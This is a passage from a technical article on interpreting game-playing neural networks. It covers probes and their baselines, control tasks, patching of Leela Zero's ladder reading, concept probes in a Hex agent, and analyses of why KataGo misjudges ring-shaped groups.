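Most of the directions from AlphaZero's search were useless by themselves, so the researchers filtered them. For each direction, they selected positions that illustrated it and used some to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept the direction only if this student learned to choose the full engine's moves in the remaining positions. The student had to be one that rarely agreed with the full engine before training, and this requirement eliminated 97.6% of the directions. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could.

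Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards, and each player improved. Their results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The study had only four players and a handful of puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that the players may just have learned to expect strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves could have tested for that.

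Even after this, the concepts were hard to define. Two puzzles for one concept both involve a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice, but the researchers admit it isn't obvious what else the puzzles have in common. This limits the method's use for diagnosis, because without a definition no one can compute a concept's true value and check whether the network got it wrong.

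## Checking what a probe's success means

A probe can score well even if the network has learned nothing about the concept. In a hypothetical example, a probe reads one layer of a Go network and predicts whether a group has at least five liberties. It is right in 92% of test positions, and the correct answer is "yes" in half of them. Much of that accuracy could come from the input, the large number of activations, the probe's own training, or a correlate of liberties such as group size.

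### What a layer adds to the input

The simplest check is to train the same probe on the network's input. This is especially important for KataGo, whose input already marks groups with one, two or three liberties.

It may seem odd that a probe could ever do better on a later layer, since everything in that layer comes from the input. In fact, no layer can add information. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. When activations depend only on the input, the data-processing inequality guarantees that

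I(concept; input) ≥ I(concept; activations)

A Go position fully determines its liberty counts, so the network cannot add information about them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add that if no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations contain as much information about a property as the input does. A perfect probe would then do equally well on every layer, and we could learn nothing about the network from its score.

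Layers differ in how easy the information is to use. McGrath and colleagues compare this to encrypting an image, which preserves all the information but makes it much harder to understand.

The L-shaped group from the rules of Go gives a small example. The empty point in its crook touches two stones, one to the left and one below. Let a be 1 if the stone on the left belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for the stone below. The point adds one liberty if a, b or both are 1. A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c. It outputs 0 when both stones are missing only if c is 0, and it then outputs 1 when either stone is present alone only if each weight is 1. With those values, the probe outputs 2 when both are present, which counts the liberty twice.

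Now suppose that a layer computes

h₁ = a + b  and  h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

The difference h₁ − h₂ is 1 whenever at least one of the stones is present, so a linear probe can now count the liberty correctly. The layer hasn't created any information, and it has lost some, because h₁ and h₂ don't distinguish a lone stone on the left from a lone stone below. But the next layer also begins with a weighted sum, so it can now use the correct count in a single step.

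### What an untrained network already provides

A layer with random weights can also make a concept easier for a probe to read. AlphaZero's chess input has 7,616 numbers, while each layer has 16,384 activations. These activations combine the squares in many new ways, and some of the combinations will be useful by luck. Researchers can measure this effect by training the same probe on a copy of the network with random parameters.

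A probe can be almost as accurate on the untrained copy as on the trained model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict words' parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on the second of the layers that combine each word with its context, and 96.3% accurate when those layers had random weights.

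### Whether the probe learned the task itself

Hewitt and Liang therefore added a control task. They gave each word a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

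| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had learned the grammar. The linear probe's selectivity is 31.4 on the trained second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, although its accuracy is nearly the same on both. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

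Testing a probe on new data reveals cruder memorisation. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes on language models fitted their training data well, but only 165 of them also did well on new data. The control task is meant to detect memorisation that this test misses because words from the training data recur in the test data.

Control tasks are harder to design for games because whole board positions rarely recur. As a control, McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number for each chess position. No probe can predict such numbers for new positions, so this control would mainly catch mistakes such as test positions leaking into the training set. Belinkov (2021) also notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words. In Go, researchers could assign the random labels to something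 that recurs, such as the shape of a small group.

Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity altogether. They argue that extracting information from activations and learning the task from them are the same thing, so researchers should use the most accurate probe and not penalise it for memorising. This advice is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much information a layer contains. For diagnosing a blunder, it matters more whether later layers could easily have used the information, and a simple probe's success is better evidence of that.

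Another problem is that accuracy on random labels depends on the network as well as the probe. Random labels are easier to learn from a layer that makes words easy to recognise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

### Correlates of the concept

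In ordinary Go games, larger groups tend to have more liberties. A probe for liberties could therefore rely on a group's size instead, and it would be about as accurate on new games as on old ones. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probing can't distinguish a concept from a confounder, meaning something else that varies with it.

One check is to measure how well the correlate alone predicts the probe's target. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a language model has already seen a set of test questions, and compares them with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the questions. In Go, the equivalent would be a model given only crude facts such as the group's size and the move number.

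Another check is to shuffle the labels only among examples that share the same value of the correlate. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a right answer when researchers transplant them. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same point. Control probes trained on the shuffled labels could still learn which points were promising, but not which activations from the same point would succeed. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. In Go, researchers could shuffle the liberty labels among groups of the same size.

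The most direct check is to test the probe in positions where the concept and the correlate don't occur together, such as those with large groups that enemy stones have almost sealed in or small groups in open space. Some concepts are too closely linked to test this way. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king. Its owner can't move it out of danger without exposing the king to check, so "the queen can be captured" and "the king is in check" can't vary independently. Rings are easier to test because the two positions in a minimal pair can differ in whether a ring is closed while having the same liberty count.

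### What remains of the 92%

The table below continues the invented example with made-up numbers. In the random-label row, each group shape has a fixed random label, as suggested above. All the other rows use the real liberty labels.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Points left of the 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 42 |
| Same probe and layer, random labels | 60% | 32 |
| Group size alone | 81% | 11 |
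| Same probe on the raw input | 84% | 8 |
| Same probe on the untrained network | 88% | 4 |

The baselines overlap, so it would be wrong to subtract them all from the probe's score. The most important comparison is with the highest baseline, which the probe exceeds by 4 points. Selectivity alone, at 32 points, would have made the result look much more impressive.

In 1,000 test positions, the probe makes 120 errors on the untrained network and 80 on the trained one, so the four-point gain in accuracy means that training has removed a third of the errors. But this falls far short of showing that the network has learned to count liberties correctly in 92% of positions.

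### Unfamiliar positions

A probe that works on ordinary positions may fail on the unusual ones that matter for a diagnosis. A random split into training and test sets won't reveal this, because the same kinds of position end up in both. To detect it, researchers have to leave one kind of position out of training and test on it separately.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on a language model by leaving one of 29 datasets out of training at a time. Among other measures, it reported the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC was 0.998 on familiar data, but even the best type of probe averaged only 0.918 on the left-out datasets. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 12.

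If a liberty probe trained on ordinary groups failed on rings, the network might be miscounting, or it might be storing the correct count in a form the probe hadn't learned to read. Researchers could then train a second probe on some rings and test it on rings from other games. If that probe predicted the true counts and beat the same baselines on rings alone, the correct count would be available in the network. Researchers could also test the first probe on broken rings. If it failed on those too, the cause might be the length of the group rather than the closed loop.

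### Why a low score does not show absence

A linear probe's failure shows only that this probe couldn't recover the concept from this layer. A penalty like the one that may have hidden pawn concepts in AlphaZero could be responsible, or the concept might be in another layer or in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Belinkov quotes early studies of language models that took a low score to mean that the network didn't represent the property.

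A more flexible probe can help if the concept is in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Hewitt and Liang also had probes predict which other word in a sentence each word depends on. A simple probe reached 89.0%, and a neural network with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. But its selectivity was only 1.9, so it is unclear how much of the neural network's advantage came from ELMo. A flexible probe therefore needs the same comparisons with the input and an untrained network.

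Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to extract labels from a network's activations. They estimate the length of the shortest code that could transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The code is short if a simple probe predicts the labels well, and longer if the probe has to be complicated or makes many errors. Its length indicates how available the information is, rather than just whether it is present.

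Researchers should also check that the probe could have succeeded. Belinkov describes studies that trained a separate model to predict the property directly from the input. If even that model fails, the problem may be the labels or the amount of data. Researchers can test the rest of the procedure by probing for something known to be in the network, such as one of KataGo's input labels.

### Concepts and play in Hex

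In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of play to study an AlphaZero agent for Hex. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and the pieces never move or come off the board. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and White tries to connect the left and right. The agent played on a 9×9 board, and its main network had eight layers.

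The researchers chose nine concepts, each a pattern of cells:

- **Bridge:** two pieces share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other and connects the pieces.
- **Crescent, trapezoid and span:** three larger patterns that offer several ways to connect.
- **Edge template:** a piece is certain to connect to an edge of the board.
- **Ladder bottleneck and ladder escape:** in a ladder, one player keeps pushing forward and the other has to block every move. At a bottleneck, the defender holds. With an escape, a piece already in the ladder's path lets the attacker through.
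- **Dead and captured cells:** a dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player already. Neither is worth filling.

For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards. They placed the pattern in different locations and added random enemy pieces. For boards without the concept, they used similar numbers of pieces but scattered the pieces of the pattern. In the short-term version of a concept, the pattern was connected to the edges of the board, so using it would win the game immediately. The long-term version didn't have this connection.

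The control scrambles each board by moving every cell's contents to a randomly chosen cell, using the same rearrangement for every board. New probes are then trained to predict the original labels from the network's activations on the scrambled boards. Selectivity here is the original probes' accuracy on real boards minus the new probes' accuracy on scrambled ones. Hewitt and Liang's control scrambles the labels instead of the input.

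A linear probe on the raw board should do equally well on both versions, because its weights can be rearranged to match the cells. An untrained copy of this network shouldn't favour real boards either, because its first layer connects every unit to every cell, and the initial weights don't depend on which cells are neighbours. Positive selectivity is therefore good evidence that the network learned something about Hex. The same control would be less conclusive for KataGo, whose convolutions combine neighbouring points even before training.

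Selectivity was high for short-term concepts and slightly lower for long-term ones. It was also lower for dead and captured cells. The ladder concepts had low selectivity because probes could detect them easily even on scrambled boards. The researchers suggest this is because ladders occur along the edges and so have fewer possible arrangements.

By the end of training, probes for long-term concepts were most accurate in the middle layers, and probes for short-term concepts in the last layers. Networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they didn't test. Short-term concepts may need information from more of the board, and hence more layers, or they may be closer to the output because they directly determine the next move.

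To test whether the agent could use the concepts, the researchers built 100 boards for each one. For the seven concepts that help a player connect, they set up the boards so that the opponent would win unless the agent completed the pattern. In a bridge test, for example, the opponent takes one of the two shared cells and the agent must take the other. The tests had to be this strict because AlphaZero's training doesn't reward faster wins. In one already-won position, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. For dead and captured cells, the agent played the game out against itself and passed the test if it never filled the useless cell.

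By the end of training, the probe results largely matched the agent's play. The agent could use all seven connecting concepts to win, but it still filled useless cells in about 25% of the tests for useless-cell concepts, where the probes had also done worse. Wasting a move in a won position doesn't change the result, so training did little to teach the network these concepts. Ladders were an exception, because the agent played them successfully even though the probe's selectivity was low. The easy control explains this better than a missing concept does.

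The agent's test results began to improve about halfway through training, before the probes' accuracy did, and the agent passed more often with search than with the policy head alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search found the winning replies first and that the network learned the concepts as it learned to predict the search's moves. The probes might partly explain this order, since they could have missed an early non-linear representation of a concept. But search can find a short forced win by trying moves, so correct play at this stage didn't require the network to represent the concept.

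The policy head had begun to give the correct moves more probability even earlier, though not yet enough to pass the test. To check whether the network was first learning which cells are neighbours, the researchers compared the first layer's weights for different cells. The weights for neighbouring cells became similar only after play had begun to improve, so learning which cells are neighbours doesn't explain the early change.

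All the connecting tests also involve stopping an opponent who is about to win, so the agent might have passed some of them with a general blocking rule. The researchers didn't check whether the agent misplayed the boards on which the probe made errors, and diagnosing a particular blunder would require that comparison.

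## Reading Go concepts out of Go networks

Many Go terms are hard to define in code. A program can easily check whether four stones are in a row, but nobody has a precise rule for good "shape" or for "sente", which roughly means having the initiative. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, therefore took the labels for their probes from what people had written about games.

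### Turning comments into concepts

The comments came from the Go Teaching Ladder, where members sent in games and stronger volunteers reviewed them move by move. Tomlin and colleagues used 9,524 games on full-sized boards, with 458,182 comments. The median comment was 14 words long.

The researchers picked the 30 most frequent Go terms and labeled each position "yes" or "no" for each term, depending on whether the comment on that position contained the term. For example, a position is labeled "yes" for atari, a threat to capture stones on the next move, if its comment contains the word "atari". This holds even if the comment explains that a move is not atari. For comparison, the researchers also made labels for 60 ordinary words, such as "the", "white" and "hope".

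They also wrote code to find four patterns on the board itself: eyes, walls, cuts (moves that stop two enemy groups from connecting) and ladders. The word "ladder" was not among the 30 terms, so its label came only from the board. Players rarely play ladders out, so the code looked for moves that would start or continue one. It marked an empty point if that point was a group's last liberty and playing there would leave the group with exactly two liberties.

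The researchers probed two policy networks. One was trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached 1 kyu, a good amateur level, on the Online Go Server. Its input sorts stones by colour and by how many liberties their group has. The other was ELF OpenGo, one of the self-play engines that lost games to the ring attack. Its input includes several previous positions but no liberty counts.

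For every label, they trained a separate linear probe on the raw board and on each layer. They scored the probes by AUC, where random guessing gets 0.5. The scores below are for the best layer.

| Word in the comment | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
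| Ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Alive | safe from capture | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Connected | adjacent or nearby stones | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The average over all 30 terms was 0.68 for the imitation network and 0.70 for ELF OpenGo. For the four patterns that code found on the board, the averages were 0.96 and 0.98.

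Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Pincers and joseki mostly come up early in a game, so a probe could do well by detecting that the board is nearly empty. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than almost every Go term. Tomlin and colleagues think such words tend to appear alongside certain Go concepts. Overall, though, the Go terms were clearly easier to predict than the ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy.

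Probes for board patterns did best in early layers, while probes for words in comments did best in later ones. The researchers take this to mean that the later layers hold abstractions like those in human commentary. Another possibility is that commentators write about whatever matters most in a position, which is also the information the later layers need to choose a move.

### How much the noise hides

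Commentators often leave out an atari or an eye because both players can see it. They also mention things that never happen on the board. Some of the 30 terms have other meanings, such as "me", which is the Japanese word for an eye but also an English pronoun.

An invented example shows how much this could lower a score. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 positions contain an atari. Commentators mention it in 40 of them, and they use the word in 20 of the other 800 while discussing moves that nobody played. A probe that detects atari perfectly would say "yes" in 40 of the 60 positions with the word and in 160 of the 940 without it. If tied pairs count as half, its AUC would be

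(1 + 40/60 − 160/940) / 2 ≈ 0.75

The real scores for atari were 0.69 and 0.73, which are equally compatible with a network that represents atari perfectly and one that represents it only roughly. A probe could even score above 0.75 here by learning which ataris people mention, and that has little to do with whether the network can recognise one.

The board labels avoid most of this noise. Ladders were by far the hardest of them to predict, and were harder to predict from the imitation network, which often misplayed them, than from ELF OpenGo. But Tomlin and colleagues describe their evidence of the imitation network's mistakes as anecdotal, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that ELF OpenGo also often mishandled ladders. A comparison of only two networks also can't establish that a concept is harder to predict from networks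 that play it poorly.

### Ladders in Leela Zero

The forced moves of a ladder form a staircase that runs diagonally across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is already in the path, the group can reach it and escape.

Ladders are a good test of long-range reading in a convolutional network because the ladder breaker may be far from where the chase begins and the right answer is easy to state.

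*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) studies how Leela Zero reads ladders. Unlike KataGo, Leela Zero gets no information about ladders or liberties in its input. Its largest network has 40 blocks, each outputting 256 board-sized grids called channels. Du turned search off and looked only at the network.

For each test, Du generated the start of a ladder and made two boards, one with a breaker and one without. Du varied the ladder's location and starting length and the breaker's position. Black was always the attacker and had the next move. Across the 50 pairs, the average log probability of the move that continues the ladder was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one. These correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%, so the network clearly distinguishes the two cases.

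Du's test was narrow. It used only two starting lengths, because the network performed much worse on shorter and longer ladders, and it concentrated on ladders running from the top right to the bottom left. A convolutional network doesn't automatically treat a rotated board the same way, and Leela Zero has separate mechanisms for the four directions.

### Finding the channel that matters

Du's main tool was patching. The network processes the board without a breaker, but some of its activations are swapped for those it produced on the board with one. If L stands for the log probability of the ladder move, the effect of a patch is

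effect = (L patched − L without breaker) / (L with breaker − L without breaker)

An effect of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means the network treats the ladder move as if the breaker were on the board.

The same experiment also ablates everything outside the patch. One can think of it as running the network on the board with the breaker while overwriting the activations outside the patch with values from the board without the breaker. Du considers this more principled than setting activations to zero or to their average.

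Du patched the connections between layers and found that the first five blocks work differently from the rest and have a very large effect on the output. The computation had looked spread out when Du patched each channel at every layer, because 152 of the 256 channels had an effect of at least 1%.

Patching channel 118 alone in those five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, while patching the next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%. Given the averages above, an effect of 79.9% would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The patch replaces 1,805 of the 462,080 numbers that the five blocks output.

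The network also seems to evaluate the ladder almost as early as its architecture allows. Each block contains two 3×3 convolutions, so information can travel at most two points per block in any direction. On one of Du's boards, information needs at least four blocks to get from the breaker to the ladder move, and channel 118 differs sharply between the two versions of that board by layer 4.

The 79.9% is not a share of a fixed total. As a commenter on the post pointed out, some patches can have negative effects, so the positive ones could add up to more than 100%. Du also patched in only one direction, from the board with a breaker to the board without. This shows that channel 118 is nearly enough to make the network avoid the ladder. To test whether the network needs the channel, one would patch in the other direction and see whether the network starts playing into broken ladders.

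### What stayed unexplained

Du couldn't fully explain how the signal in channel 118 arises. Du searched for the activations that feed it and found 154 combinations of layer and channel in the first four blocks. Together, these accounted for an effect of 31.5%, about 40% of channel 118's effect. After the first five blocks, the information also spreads over so many channels that Du decided not to trace the whole path.

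Channel 118 does not recognise ladders either. When Du moved one black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the policy head's output changed completely, but the activations in channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel probably responds to something simpler, such as a defending stone on a certain diagonal, and other parts of the network determine whether that matters. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who contributed to the ladder work, found apparently similar early channels for the other three directions.

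Du wanted to know whether the network searches ahead internally. A few channels seemed to simulate the ladder being played out, but they did not affect the ladder move. Du concluded from this and the early judgement in channel 118 that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics.

These channels show why decodability isn't enough. A probe might well have recovered the ladder's path from them, and a researcher who stopped there could have concluded that the network simulates ladders move by move. Tomlin and colleagues make no causal claims for the same reason. Their comment labels show which concepts a probe can decode, but not which ones affect the choice of move. Patching shows which channels the network uses, but not what those channels represent. For example, "ladder detector" would have seemed a reasonable label for channel 118 without the extra test on a board with no ladder.

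The approaches also differ a lot in how much work they require. Tomlin and colleagues covered 30 terms in two networks with one procedure, whereas Du needed specially made boards and many interventions to partly explain one tactic in one direction. It makes sense to use probes to narrow down where a concept might be, then patch only the few places that look promising.

### Where Leela Zero stores information

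Du also found that information about a point on the board usually stays at that point from layer to layer of a Go network, and that information in a channel usually stays in that channel. This helps when training a probe that uses the same weights at every point.

However, some channels store everything one row below the point it describes. The policy head uses the top row of the board to evaluate passing, and the shift keeps information about ordinary moves out of that row. A probe that reads only the activations at a stone's own point would miss anything stored this way, so it should probably read the neighbouring points as well. Information about who is winning is even harder to read point by point, because the value head takes it from checkerboard-like patterns across the board.

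To test the account of passing, Du predicted from the weights that strong moves in the third row from the bottom would also make passing more likely. Du made a board with such moves and compared it with three rotated or reflected copies, which are equivalent under the rules of Go. The network's probability of passing was two to three times as high on the original board as on the copies.

### Explaining the value head by patterns of stones

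It is also possible to study a network without looking at its activations. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, removed stones from the board and recorded how KataGo's estimate changed. They converted White's chance of winning, p, into a score v = log(p / (1 − p)). For two stones a and b, with the rest of the board fixed, the interaction is

I = v(both) − v(only a) − v(only b) + v(neither)

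If these four scores were 1.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the interaction would be 1, meaning that the two stones together help White by 1 more than the sum of their separate effects. The method extends to larger sets and to patterns that count as long as any one of their stones is present. The number of boards doubles with every stone, so the researchers analysed only ten stones per position, which already requires 1,024 boards. Most interactions were negligible, but explaining a single position still took about 100 to 250 interactions. Professional players could make sense of some patterns, such as one in which an extra white stone added little. Others confused them, including two sets of three stones that shared two stones but favoured opposite sides.

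Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require anyone to define a concept first. But it describes how the output depends on the stones, so two networks with the same outputs would get the same explanation even if their layers differed. It therefore can't show whether a network lacks a liberty count or has one that later layers override. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) also explain engines' moves without examining the engines' internals, and they note that their scores don't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning.

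### Liberties, eyes and life and death

In 2026, Yang, Meng and Wen trained a small GPT-style network, rather than a self-play engine, on life-and-death problems, which are local puzzles about whether a group can survive. The model learned to predict moves from board positions written as sequences, without being given the rules. The researchers then probed it for several of the concepts that matter for the ring attack, and found activations that matched liberties, eyes and the status of groups. They also altered the activations to test their effect on the model's predictions. They report 94.7% for the correctness of the model's sequences and 92.1% for the validity of its outcomes. Both figures measure how well the model handles the problems, not how accurate the probes are.

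*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a Go network whose attention layers let each point on the board draw directly on any other. In one game, the attention from one point fell only on white stones that stayed alive until the end, even though they were scattered across the board. In a ladder position, it fell on three stones trying to escape and on the distant stone they could connect to. These examples are suggestive, but they come from two selected games, and no intervention shows that the attention patterns affect the network's play.

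A network's answers can also reveal trouble with liberties. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested a language model trained to play and discuss Go on 1,000 minimal pairs of positions. In each pair, a certain move gives atari in one position but not in the other, where one stone is in a different place and the threatened group therefore has an extra liberty. The model was right about both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it answered "atari" for both. When a move put a single group in atari, the model recognised this 69.8% of the time for groups of two stones but 58.0% for groups of five or more.

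Chen and colleagues suggest that larger groups make liberties harder to track. The drop is consistent with this, but only 119 examples had five or more stones. The test also relies on the model's output, which could misuse the word "atari" even if the model represents the liberty count correctly.

Probes for liberties also face the problem that a strong network may not represent the number of empty neighbouring points. In the discussion of Du's post, an expert player argues that a network is more likely to track "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye. If the opponent has to make a connecting move before it is safe to fill the other, the capture takes three moves, and the group has three fighting liberties. With a probe trained on the literal count, "three" would count as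 an error, even though it is more useful for winning the capturing race.

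## Whether KataGo represents liberties correctly in the groups it misjudges

KataGo's input already marks groups with one, two or three liberties, so finding those counts with a probe is not evidence of what the network has learned. The useful targets are counts of four or more and whether a group is safe.

The input even shows whether some groups are safe. Wu lists two input grids that mark areas a player would keep even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row, and three that mark stones a ladder would capture now or would have captured on either of the last two turns. Researchers who probe for safety should leave out these groups for the same reason.

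KataGo's liberty grids reduce a known weakness of Go engines. According to Wang and colleagues, engines occasionally fail to detect that a player can capture a very large group on the next move, in slightly unusual positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly.

KataGo's input marks groups that have one, two or three liberties. The attacker can fill only one liberty per move, so a ring normally goes through all three stages before its capture. Yet KataGo's win estimate often stays high until one move before the capture. In those games, the network probably received the right count and still rated the ring as safe.

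KataGo failed in a similar way earlier in the attacker's training, when most of the attacker's targets were not rings. It often lost a large group by filling one of that group's last two liberties to keep two groups connected. The input gives the liberty count before a move but not after it, so this isn't quite a failure to use a number in the input.

Researchers could investigate this without a probe by collecting lost rings with two or three liberties left, turning search off, and checking whether KataGo still rates them as safe. If it does, a missing liberty count can't be the reason, although the network might also compute a conflicting count of its own.

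### The ownership head

Wu added an output to KataGo, called the ownership head, that predicts who will own each point, and therefore which groups will survive. It gives each point a number between −1 (the opponent) and 1 (the player to move). It works much like a probe that uses the same weights at every point, except that Wu trained it together with the network. In training, the ownership errors over the whole board carry the same total weight as the error on the game's result. KataGo doesn't use this output to choose moves.

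Researchers can average the ownership values over a lost ring's stones to see what KataGo predicts will happen to the ring. Suppose KataGo is to move and its ring has 40 stones. An average near 1 would mean that the network predicts the ring will survive, so the error would already be present in the ownership head's prediction. An average near −1, alongside a 99% win estimate, would mean that the network predicts the ring will be lost but that this barely affects its win estimate. That would be surprising, because losing those 40 points to the opponent changes the score by 80.

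The ownership head shows the network's final prediction for the ring, but not how the network reached it. A safety probe on the last layer would add little to this, so it would be more useful on earlier layers. If the probe classified the ring as dead at some middle layer and the ownership head then marked it as safe, that would be good evidence of misdirected computation.

### Counting liberties around a ring

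Wu hypothesizes that KataGo passes liberty totals from stone to stone and counts the same liberties repeatedly around a ring. In his example, a stone with one liberty to its north receives a total of three from the east, so it passes four to the west. It also receives one from the west, so it passes two to the east. If an enemy stone is to the south, it passes no total for this group in that direction.

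Suppose that 12 stones form a line with five liberties, each touching only one stone. At every step, each stone passes on

total passed right = own liberties + total received from the left

and does the same in the other direction. A stone's reading is its own liberties plus the totals it has received from both sides. After 11 steps, every stone reads 5. Further steps change nothing, because the stones at the ends receive nothing from outside.

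If the two ends are joined into a ring with the same five liberties, the totals go all the way round in 12 steps. The count from each direction is then five, so a stone's combined count is about 10. After 24 steps, the count from each direction is 10 and the combined count is about 20.

| Steps | Reading in the line | Reading in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 or less | 5 or 6 |
| 12 | 5 | 10 or 11 |
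| 24 | 5 | 20 or 21 |

In the ring, the higher number is for stones that have a liberty of their own or, at six steps, for stones directly opposite one. For a ring of n stones with L liberties, the reading after t steps is roughly 2tL/n, so the same number of layers overcounts a short ring more than a long one. The reading also passes the correct value as it rises, so a probe on a single early layer could find a correct count that later layers make too high.

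A real network wouldn't follow this procedure exactly. Each layer has its own weights, so the network could stop adding at some depth. It would also need to handle liberties that touch two stones. But a 40-block network has about 80 convolutions, which is enough for a total to travel around most rings more than once.

To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to keep track of where each liberty came from, or which stones it had already included. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, shouldn't cause the problem, because a few layers can take in the whole shape. Such loops are also extremely common, and the network has to recognise them anyway to count eyes.

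Wu is more than 70% confident in the general explanation that the errors come from local convolutions and too few rings in the training data, but that confidence does not extend to the details of the counting.

The LessWrong post that Wu was commenting on questioned whether miscounting around a loop could fully explain the failure, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo handles interior liberties well until there is a large loop. He had also found that the misjudgement went away when he edited many of the attack positions to break the ring while keeping the stones inside it surrounded. One way to do this is with a crosscut, a two-by-two square in which each colour holds one diagonal. With the ring intact, the misjudgement persisted whether most of the liberties were outside the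 ring or shared with the enclosed group.

Wu's reply argues convincingly that the closed loop matters, but it doesn't show that KataGo counts too many liberties. He observed only the network's outputs, and any other computation that goes wrong on closed loops would produce the same results.

KataGo may instead be miscounting eyes. If the network passed eye counts along the stones in the same way, it could count one eye twice and represent the ring as having two. This would explain KataGo's confidence better than extra liberties would, because a group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, while a group with 20 liberties and no eyes can still die if all the groups around it are alive. Counting an eye twice would also explain how KataGo could judge a ring with only two liberties to be safe, since many living groups have exactly two.

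Wu also tried ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent engine modelled on AlphaZero), and all three badly misjudged them. He reports that KataGo's predictions changed dramatically within two months once a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games started from ring positions, and infers that such positions had previously been much rarer than that. This supports his claim about the training data, but a network could improve like this whether it had been miscounting liberties, miscounting eyes or misusing a correct count.

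### Where the activations differ

Wang and colleagues looked for the failure inside KataGo by comparing nine saved versions of the 40-block network: the one their attacker had mainly trained against, four earlier ones and four later ones. The two latest had trained on ring positions. They gave each version the same lost ring from a real game, without search, and measured how much its activations at each layer differed from those of the attacker's main target.

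The versions hardly differed up to about layer 11. The latest version then gradually diverged from the others, and the gap was pronounced from layer 16 and especially from layers 21 and 22. When activations were first averaged within each channel, both retrained versions separated from the rest at around layer 21.

The amount of training can't explain this, because the earliest version came about 1.02 billion training steps before the attacker's main target and the latest came about as many steps after it, yet the latest differed far more. The researchers suggest that KataGo's misjudgement happens in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21. But these measurements come from a single position with a ring, so they don't show whether the retrained versions differ as much on ordinary positions.

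The researchers then looked at individual channels. Two of the 256 channels at layer 26 stood out, and they call these M4 and K15. They compared these channels in several ways, using the minimal pairs described earlier.

| Comparison | Change in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|
| Original and retrained network, same lost ring | Strong |
| Lost ring closed and broken, real game | Strong |
| Lost ring closed and broken, position built by hand | Strong, with the opposite sign |
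| Living ring closed and left incomplete | Clear but fainter |
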